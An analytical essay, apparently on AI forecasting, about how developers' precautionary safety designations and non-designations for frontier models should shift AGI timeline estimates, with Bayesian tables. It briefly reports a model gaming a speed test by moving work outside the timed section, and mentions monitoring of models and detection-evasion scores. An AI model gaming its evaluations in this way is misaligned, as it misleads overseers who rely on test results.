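Safeguards can also turn customers away. Axios reported in September that OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Anthropic changed course in June after critics objected that it was quietly downgrading certain requests to its most capable model, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

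Warnings also bring political trouble. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes a US senator's attack on Amodei's "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. A public statement that a model may be dangerous could help a plaintiff show that the company had foreseen the harm. But staying silent is legally risky too if internal documents later reveal the same doubt.

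Burdens like these are much smaller for a routine designation. OpenAI already had the safeguards running on ChatGPT agent when it rated GPT-5 High in biology, so the advertising argument fits the later biology ratings better than it fits Astra.

### When a cost makes a signal credible

A designation's expense does not by itself show that the designation is honest. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when an expensive signal is honest. In its main example, employers cannot see whether an applicant will produce 1 unit of value or 2, but they can see the applicant's education. Education does not make anyone more productive, and an amount y of it costs a less productive person y and a more productive person y/2.

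Employers pay 2 to applicants who have at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises an applicant's pay by 1. Less productive people will not meet a requirement above 1, because it would cost them more than they gain. More productive people will meet any requirement below 2, because education costs them half as much. With a requirement between 1 and 2, employers can therefore tell from education who is more productive. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

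OpenAI's new monitoring is a serious expense, but a company seeking publicity would face the same percentage overhead for a false alarm. The system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and that percentage does not depend on whether Astra can really break into hardened systems.

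The designation also accounts for only part of the computing power used for monitoring. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The decision of 7 August extended it to everything else Astra does with tools. Suppose OpenAI uses 30 units of computing power on the work it would monitor anyway and 10 on Astra's other work with tools. At 20%, monitoring would use 8 more units, 2 of them because of the designation. The real split is unknown. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing power it monitors, and that it will not pass the cost on to customers.

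Delay may even discourage honest warnings about strong models more than false alarms about mediocre ones, because postponing a strong model loses more revenue.

Two things can restore the difference that Spence's argument requires. A company that cares about preventing harm gains more from safeguards when its model is more likely to be dangerous, so expensive safeguards will deter it from designating doubtful cases. And a company that announces its model crossed a threshold risks embarrassment if outside testers find otherwise. "Cannot rule out" carries little of that risk, since a disappointing model does not prove that the company had no reason for doubt.

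### Why the incentives do not cancel

Publicity can be added to the earlier formula for the action threshold. Let A be what the company gains from the attention, whether or not the model has crossed. It should then designate the model when

p > (K − A) / (K + L)

If the needless cost K is 6 units and the loss L is 9, the action threshold is 40% when publicity is worth nothing and 20% when it is worth 3 units. If publicity is worth 6 units, the company would designate every model. Political scrutiny that adds 3 units of cost would raise the threshold from 20% back to 40%, so the two incentives cancel in this simple case.

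The effects of competition and publicity no longer cancel out when one of them depends on whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. Publicity mostly adds false alarms, because a cautious developer already designates nearly every model that has crossed. Costs can deter false alarms, but they can also discourage a company from designating a strong model that it wants to sell. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the effects separately for models that have crossed and models that have not. The next table gives these estimates for illustrative inputs, again starting from a 39.5% chance of a crossing and a 30% chance of the AGI milestone by the end of 2032.

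| Incentives at work | Designated if crossed | Designated if not crossed | Share of models designated | AGI forecast after a designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 40% | 61.7% | 32.8% |
| Publicity encourages doubtful designations | 98% | 60% | 75.0% | 31.6% |
| Costs deter mainly doubtful designations | 90% | 20% | 47.7% | 34.6% |
| Costs deter designations of strong models, publicity encourages doubtful ones | 75% | 53% | 61.7% | 31.1% |

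In the last row, the incentives offset each other in the number of models the company designates, which is the same as in the baseline. But the designation raises the forecast by 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.8, because false alarms have replaced some of the correct designations.

### Anthropic and OpenAI, May to July 2025

Competition also affects how much a forecaster can learn from several companies at once. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. On 18 June, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to receive a High rating in biology, and on 17 July it gave ChatGPT agent that rating. Someone following the news could have counted three warnings in two months.

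OpenAI's June statement and its July rating concerned the same expected progress. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the higher risk level.

The decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI were more independent, but both companies were improving the same general kind of model and were worried about the same threat. Heidecke was concerned that novices might reproduce weapons that experts already understood, which is close to Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold. If models across the industry were becoming more useful to novices, the two designations partly reflected the same development. The second designation would still help show that Anthropic had not simply misread its own results.

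Shared tests could also have led both companies into the same mistake. Both used a set of virology questions that was already saturated, though those questions probably did not trigger either decision. Expert advisers could have a similar effect if they raised the same worry with several companies. OpenAI said in June that it was working with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain and had studied laboratory work with Los Alamos National Laboratory. But the two companies did have some separate evidence, since Opus 4 stood out in Anthropic's own planning trial and ChatGPT agent stood out at searching the literature.

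Whether OpenAI imitated Anthropic is harder to establish. Anthropic had shown that a company could act on doubt alone, and Axios mentioned Anthropic's activation of its safeguards when reporting OpenAI's June warning. But OpenAI already expected in April, before Anthropic acted, that its models would soon be able to help novices, so Anthropic's example cannot explain that expectation. The example may still have made OpenAI more willing to act before it had proof.

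In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating "even without definitive evidence of risk" and hoped that such care would become standard across the industry. Teran wrote for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Such praise gives other companies a good reason to take similar precautions, which makes later designations weaker evidence of capability.

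### The cost of double counting

A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of three designations if they are independent, meaning that, given whether AGI arrives by the end of 2032, one designation does not change the probability of another. At the baseline ratio of 1.14 each, the combined ratio is 1.14³, or about 1.48, which raises a 30% forecast to about 38.8%. If all three designations repeat one signal, the combined ratio stays at 1.14 and the forecast rises only to about 32.8%. Treating the repeats as independent would overstate the forecast by six percentage points.

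Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Suppose the leading companies' models have either all crossed the threshold or all fallen short, and each company's tests make mistakes independently. The probability of three designations is 0.95³ if the models have crossed and 0.40³ if they have not. With the same 50% and 35% chances of a crossing as before, the combined ratio is 1.35 and the forecast rises to 36.6%. The first designation has a ratio of 1.14, the second 1.11 and the third 1.07. Each adds less than the one before because the forecaster is already more confident that the models have crossed. Further designations cannot raise the forecast above 38.0%, its value if the crossing were certain.

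If companies tend to make the same mistakes, their designations should raise the forecast even less. For the summer of 2025, we count one designation each from Anthropic and OpenAI, treating OpenAI's June statement as early notice of its July rating. If the companies' mistakes were independent, the two designations would raise the forecast to 35.2%. But if a false alarm at Anthropic made one at OpenAI 80% likely instead of 40%, because of shared tests or a shared readiness to act on doubt, the forecast would rise only to 33.3%. That is half a point more than after Anthropic's designation alone.

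The lower figure seems more accurate for 2025, since both companies had decided to prepare for a threshold crossing before they had good evidence of one. A second designation would deserve more weight if it came from a company that had not expected to make one and had relied on tests its rivals did not use.

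## What a confirmed finding adds: OpenAI's Astra

Most precautionary designations never get a clear answer. OpenAI's doubt about Astra's hacking ability lasted only 25 days before the company concluded that the model had crossed the threshold and published its reasons. A forecaster can therefore compare how much the doubt, the conclusion and the test results behind them should each change a timeline.

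### From doubt to confirmation

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is the ability to build zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. ("Hardened" systems have extra defences against attack.) The second is the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reads as if a model must meet both. It also says that the threshold had "remained theoretical" until Astra.

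On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level, a decision it had made the night before. It cited expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, which indicated large advances in cybersecurity and autonomous coding, but it gave no scores. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of its hacking capabilities.

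Outsiders learned that day that OpenAI had private results strong enough to make it slow down work on Astra. They already knew that AI models could hack on their own, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. But Astra had played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had rated its best public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. The announcement was almost the only evidence outsiders had, so it deserved some weight even though it was vague.

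On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence about Astra "preliminary" and gave no results, but it mentioned "rapid progress in our internal research", which hinted at progress on more than one model. A forecaster could have moved an AGI date slightly earlier because of that phrase, whether or not Astra turned out to be Critical.

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and this time it described some results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had learned about some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. It also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating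 system.

The system card, published on 3 September, added detail and caveats. OpenAI said its experts had supervised the browser and operating-system trials for safety but had given Astra no ideas or direction. Astra had the targets' source code, access to the web and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents working under it). It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into that release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

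The next table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, the outside laboratory that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, ran the last three tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Attacking software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
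| Long simulated attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection, average success | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category.

This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion, because both conditions for Critical refer to hardened targets. But the tests differed, because Irregular gave Astra no access to the public internet and its "fully hardened" may be stricter than OpenAI's "hardened". Seven challenges is also few enough that a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time. OpenAI, for its part, described successes against only two hardened targets, and it is debatable whether two count as "many".

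Later evidence supports OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated network with stronger defences than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run with their safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A simulation cannot show that Astra would defeat many real hardened systems, but the result is relevant to the second condition, and AISI is a government body that does not sell models.

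### How the results screened off the label

Test results screen off a label when, for someone who knows the results, the label has nothing to add. In the two-link model, the published results come between the crossing and the label:

pace of AI progress → crossing → test results → label

Let C again be the crossing and D the label, and let R be the published results. If OpenAI bases the label only on R, then:

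P(D | R, C) = P(D | R, not C)

Given the results, OpenAI is just as likely to apply the label whether or not Astra truly crossed the threshold. The label therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast of anyone who has read the results.

The following example uses the baseline inputs, which are illustrative assumptions. It also assumes that 90% of models that have crossed the threshold would produce results as strong as Astra's, compared with 10% of those that have not. It treats the August announcement as based on an early version of the same results.

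| What the forecaster knows | Chance that Astra crossed | Chance of the AGI milestone by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Astra | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| The August announcement | 60.8% | 32.8% |
| The published results | 85.5% | 36.1% |
| The results and the label, if the label depends only on the results | 85.5% | 36.1% |
| The results and the label, if OpenAI also has private evidence | 90.3% | 36.7% |

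For the last row, OpenAI would apply the label to 95% of models with such results that had crossed and to 60% of those that had not. OpenAI kept some evidence private, including the names of the products Astra broke into and details of how it did so. The label could so add a little to the published results, but in this example it adds only about half a percentage point.

The August announcement also adds no further evidence once the results are out. A forecaster who counted it separately would arrive at 37.1% instead of 36.1%. The label was still useful on 1 September, because OpenAI had published only some results and had not yet mentioned Irregular's finding. Two days later, a forecaster could read the evidence for and against.

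The results also make it less important to settle whether Astra is really Critical. If two hardened targets are too few to count as "many", OpenAI may have applied the wrong label, and the correct one might have required weaker safeguards under its policy. But Astra would still have broken into both targets, which is what matters to a forecast of AI progress.

### What became of earlier doubts

Even with Astra's confirmation, too few earlier cases have been resolved to tell whether what developers say they cannot rule out usually turns out to be true.

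| Date | Model | Level in doubt | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, CBRN weapons | Never settled, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Never settled |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High, biology and chemistry | Never settled |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Superseded by stronger models |
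| August 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Confirmed on 1 September |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, biology and chemistry | Still precautionary at launch |

The list covers the main cases but omits several later models that received the same biology rating. No developer appears to have withdrawn any of these designations. In September, OpenAI still described GPT-5.3-Codex only as the first model it had "treated as" High in cybersecurity, and by then it had retired two of the three tests it had used for that rating because they were saturated. Astra's success doesn't show whether a much weaker model had crossed a lower threshold seven months earlier.

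A safety designation that uses "determined" instead of "cannot rule out" does not necessarily report a confirmed finding. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, states that the company had "determined" that its new models meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry. But OpenAI had also written "determined" in the summary of GPT-6 Astra's biology rating, even though the detailed section of the same card called the rating precautionary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly, so new test results are unlikely to explain the firmer language.

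When only one case has been settled, its confirmation is very weak evidence that precautionary designations are accurate. Suppose a forecaster starts by considering every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After one correct case, the forecaster's best estimate of the rate is 67%, with a 95% range from 16% to 99%.

A longer record might still mislead, because developers can confirm a dangerous capability more easily than they can show its absence. Suppose 50 of 100 precautionary designations are correct, and developers eventually confirm 40 of those but clear only 5 of the others. Confirmations would then make up 40 of the 45 settled cases, or 89%, even though only 50% of the designations were correct. Differences between fields make this worse. OpenAI could ask Astra to break into a browser and watch it succeed, but nobody will run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon,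 so false alarms in biology may remain unresolved indefinitely.

OpenAI also assessed its own uncertainty. Its incentives in September were mixed because confirming the finding brought publicity as well as drawbacks, but the detailed results and AISI's later test make it unlikely that the finding was purely promotional.

### From hacking to general ability

After Astra, a forecaster no longer has to worry much about false alarms, and most of the uncertainty about the update is over what crossing the threshold implies about AGI. The next table shows the forecast if Astra certainly crossed the threshold, under three illustrative views of what its hacking skill reflects.

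| What strong hacking reflects | Chance of a crossing if AGI arrives by the end of 2032 | Chance of a crossing if it does not | AGI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly general ability | 60% | 30% | 46.2% |
| Some of both (the baseline) | 50% | 35% | 38.0% |
| Mostly training in that field | 45% | 40% | 32.5% |

One could argue that Astra has general ability because the browser trial and Irregular's long scenarios both required skills that engineers, analysts and managers also need. In the browser trial, Astra had to stay on one task for more than a day, choose where to look, abandon approaches that failed and combine many pieces of work. A person normally steers an AI model away from dead ends in this kind of research, but OpenAI's experts deliberately did not. Irregular's scenarios require planning and recovery from failure, and Astra's success rate on them more than doubled.

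Astra also improved at much more than hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. On OSWorld 2.0, in which models operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI measured, in minutes, how hard a competition mathematics problem each model could solve half the time without writing out its reasoning. Astra's limit was 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6, although AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. If one underlying advance produced all these gains, Astra's hacking ability is evidence of that advance.

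The case that the model's hacking skill is specialised rests on how easy it is to check whether a hack worked. A computer can usually detect whether the model gained access, so developers can set it a huge number of hacking problems and reward each success automatically, which is how reinforcement learning works best. Irregular's tests of real systems also give the model a security objective that a tester can verify. A company cannot train a model in the same way on legal advice or management decisions, because these may take years to prove right or wrong and experts may never agree about them.

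The gains in mathematics and computer use don't refute this argument, because those tasks also tend to have answers that a computer can check. Almost any benchmark needs such answers, so benchmarks are a poor way to find out whether AI is improving at work that lacks them. Astra's progress was also uneven. It barely improved at avoiding detection and did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several biology tests.

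OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, the other two areas it tracks. This is only weak evidence against a broad leap in ability, because OpenAI wrote each threshold around a particular danger and did not try to make them equally difficult to reach. A model could improve by the same amount in every field and still cross the cybersecurity threshold first.

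The November release is more informative. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol were Critical in cybersecurity, but that only Astra was High in AI self-improvement. Sol shows that a model can be Critical at hacking without reaching OpenAI's bar for helping with AI research, though judging by Astra, the research ability can follow quickly. A forecaster could reasonably take this as support for the middle row of the table, which treats hacking as a sign of general progress, but an unreliable one.

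The choice of row matters less to someone who follows AI closely. Astra's scores in mathematics, computer use and professional work are more direct evidence of general ability than its hacking is, and OpenAI published many of them alongside the system card. A forecaster who has already raised a forecast because of those scores should not raise it again by the full amount in the table for Astra's Critical designation.

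### Brockman's "AGI era"

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on the day of Astra's release that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. If he is right, any forecast of AGI's arrival is obsolete. He said people could eventually see Astra as that arrival ("I think it might be about this model"), but left users to decide whether the model met the definition.

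The claim that Astra is AGI was not a formal finding like the cybersecurity rating, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, notes that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

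Whether Brockman is right depends on which definition of AGI he means. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) presents his remark alongside the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much valuable work is physical, so a model that operates software might not qualify on a literal reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone excludes physical work but requires a system to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Astra's published results cover some of those occupations but do not show that it meets this standard in all of them. Brockman's claim is reasonable under a looser definition, such as a model that can do many kinds of professional work by itself.

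A forecaster should therefore not treat his remark as an early answer to the Institute's question. The remark might still have been useful evidence if he had been hinting at stronger models that nobody outside OpenAI had seen, but he was talking about a model that customers could try within days.

The cybersecurity rating cannot show whether Astra is AGI either. If Astra had been rated only High at hacking, Brockman could have made the same claim based on its mathematics, engineering and office work. A model that could break into any computer but do nothing else would be Critical under OpenAI's framework, but it would not be AGI under the charter's definition or the Institute's.

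## What it means when a model is not designated

OpenAI's decision on Astra was informative because the company could have decided otherwise. If it had concluded in September that Astra was below the Critical level, that would have been evidence for a later AGI date. Developers reach such findings about many models, and forecasters who react only to designations miss them.

### Why the two updates must balance

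Before hearing a developer's decision, a forecaster can work out what the forecast would be after each possible outcome. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal the current forecast:

P(S) = P(D) × P(S|D) + P(not D) × P(S|not D)

This rule is often called conservation of expected evidence. If a designation would raise the forecast, a non-activation must lower it.

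In the baseline example, the developer designates the model in 12,345 of the 20,000 imagined futures, and the AGI forecast in those is 32.8%. In the other 7,655, the developer leaves the model below the tier, and the milestone arrives by the end of 2032 in 1,950 of them, or 25.5%. The weighted average is 61.7% × 32.8% + 38.3% × 25.5%, which is 30% again.

The forecast falls by 4.5 percentage points if the model is not designated, but rises by only 2.8 if it is. The fall is larger because the forecaster expected a designation. A developer that designates 95% of the models that have crossed the threshold will also seldom clear one by mistake. If a model is not designated, the chance that it has crossed the threshold is only about 5%.

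Someone who raises the forecast after each designation but leaves it unchanged when a model is not designated breaks the rule. In the baseline, that person can predict before any announcement that the forecast will rise by 1.7 points on average. If that rise were justified, the forecast should already have been higher.

The balance changes for a tier that few people expect a model to reach. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold if the milestone is coming by the end of 2032 and a 2% chance if it is not. Suppose also that the developer designates 95% of the models that have crossed and 5% of those that have not. These inputs, like those in the examples below, are illustrative.

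| Tier | Chance of a designation | AGI forecast after a designation | AGI forecast after a non-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.7% | 32.8% | 25.5% |
| Few expect a crossing | 7.6% | 37.5% | 29.4% |

If a model is not designated at the remote tier, the forecast should barely change, because nearly everyone expected that result. A designation there would change the forecast a good deal, but only because the developer rarely raises false alarms. At the baseline's false-alarm rate of 40%, a designation would raise the forecast to only 30.8%.

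### From a reasoned rule-out to silence

The 25.5% figure assumes that the developer tested the model well and would have designated it if it had crossed the threshold. In many cases where a model is not designated, there is less assurance of this. The next table keeps the baseline chances that the model crossed the threshold and varies how likely the forecaster is to hear each kind of "no".

| What the forecaster hears | Chance if the model crossed | Chance if it did not | AGI forecast |
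|---|---|---|---|
| A rule-out with published reasons | 5% | 60% | 25.5% |
| A bare statement that no model has crossed | 30% | 60% | 28.0% |
| Silence | 80% | 90% | 29.6% |
| Nothing, because nobody assessed the model | 100% | 100% | 30.0% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 belongs in the first row. In February 2025, Anthropic published a planning-trial result below its lower bar, which was a reason to lower a forecast slightly. It also warned that the next model might need ASL-3, which was a reason to raise the forecast, so together they justified little change. The warning also made it likely that the next model, Claude Opus 4, would be designated. If a forecaster then put the chance of designation at 90%, leaving Opus 4 at ASL-2 would have moved the forecast nine times as far as activating ASL-3 did.

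Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 was firmer, since it judged the model well below that level. Despite that confidence, the decision warranted almost no change in timeline forecasts, because few people expected a model to need ASL-4 in May 2025. In this respect, the case resembles the remote tier above.

Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reports that in July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said the company had not yet reached a critical capability level and cited tests run throughout development. She gave Axios no scores that a reader could check. It is also unclear whether Google would have counted a model as having reached the level if it could not rule that out. Her statement is still some evidence, because a senior executive would be taking a risk by making it if her own staff had concluded otherwise.

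A developer's silence about a model is weaker evidence, and its value depends on whether the developer would have announced a designation. Silence is some evidence that the model hasn't reached a safety tier if the company's policy requires it to disclose promptly when a model does, but it is no evidence if the company has rewritten the policy and removed that tier.

If nobody assessed a model, its lack of a designation should not change the forecast. Google, for instance, may skip the assessment when it gives a model only to trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners. A forecaster who looks only at public products may also not know that the most capable model exists if it has not been released.

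### Gemini 3 Pro and a doubt that Google dismissed

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a good example of a non-activation with reasons. Google concluded that the model had reached none of its critical levels and published a result for each area:

| Area | Result | Early-warning alert |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Accurate and occasionally usable information, without enough detail to help much | Not reached |
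| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 older hard challenges and none of 13 newer ones from start to finish | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | No significant gain over earlier models | Not reached |
| Machine-learning research | Better than Gemini 2.5, but well below the alert | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | None given |

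The threshold for machine-learning research matters most for AGI. Google found the model "substantially below" even the alert threshold, which in November 2025 was a reason to lower a forecast a little.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off the cyber alert, so the forecaster learned only that a newer model did too. The older challenges left almost no room for improvement, but the model failed all 13 newer ones, which supports Google's decision that it was below the critical level.

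Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the weapons alert, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though it did better on a set of biology benchmarks and showed no significant change on virology troubleshooting. Between the two assessments, Google revised its method to put more weight on expected real-world harm. The missing alert is therefore not evidence that Google's models had become worse at biology.

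Google was also unable at first to rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, the field where proof is hardest, but further analysis satisfied the company that it had not. Together with Astra, that gives one doubt confirmed and one dismissed. A forecaster who began by considering every accuracy rate equally likely would lower their estimate of how often such doubts prove correct from 67% to 50%, with a 95% range from 9% to 91%.

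### Anthropic's findings on automated research

The absence of a designation can matter most when the threshold is close to AGI, and the closest thresholds concern AI that does AI research. Anthropic has judged these thresholds "not crossed" each time, but with less and less confidence.

In April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had improved by more than its earlier trend predicted. Such a jump is what a forecaster would expect to see if AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic attributed it to other causes and concluded that the model did not meet the threshold of compressing two years of progress into one. An outside summary of the model's system card, *Section 2*, lists some of the scores:

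| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small, heavily used program | 190× | 399× |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34× | 52× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 20.96 points | 30.87 points |
| Building a new compiler | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in the set, so these tests could no longer support a decision not to designate it. Its score on the language-model task was also suspect, because the model moved all the work into a function that ran outside the timed section, which made the timed part look almost instant. Anthropic's case now relied more on judgement, including a staff survey and examples of the model making research mistakes that Anthropic's own scientists would not have made.

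Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had by 15 July, including Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding and other work but Anthropic did not plan to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products. The company estimated that its research was moving significantly faster than before, but not yet twice as fast.

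How large an advance Model 2 was depends on the measure. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built it for research and neglected other skills. That is plausible, but the drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 suggests that the substitution test may also be noisy. Axios noted that Anthropic said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

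Later system cards raised the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times and a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7 times. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The threshold was still formally "not crossed", but that was not a reason to expect slow progress.

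### METR's reviews

METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions about risk while finding fault with the evidence for them.

METR's May 2026 review examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR objected that Anthropic's staff survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed with Anthropic because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also saw private material, such as results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for faster research, and kept its verdict in an updated review.

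METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This matters to a forecaster because AI could already be bringing AGI closer by making Anthropic's researchers faster, even if no model can replace them.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered a different part of the August report and used only the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but they considered the evidence "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

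This is weak evidence against very advanced capability in July, but it doesn't set a precise limit. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan in secret may still be an excellent research assistant.

METR looked at automated research again in November, with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

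*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", is consistent with both 1.97 and 1.4, which would have quite different implications for a timeline.

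METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the pace of progress itself. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate from AECI scores alone was 1.9 times, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust part of METR's judgement.

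### Whether Anthropic has already crossed

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material. She reads the policy as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. METR's central estimates appear to satisfy both conditions.

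She also argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so the methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, because its productivity gain is the square of the gain in methods. She suggests that the figure today is about ten times, since good ideas become harder to find. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about twelve times, but METR treated that as very loose evidence.

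Her conclusion about the threshold is reasonable but uncertain. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. METR also estimates, again subjectively, that AI caused only about 80% of the increase. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and whether that meets the threshold depends on how strictly Anthropic applies the second condition.

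A forecaster does not need to settle whether a model has reached the threshold. A speedup of 1.8 and one of 2.0 are nearly the same evidence about AGI, even if only the second meets the threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found quick gains in METR's tests of public models too, and warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

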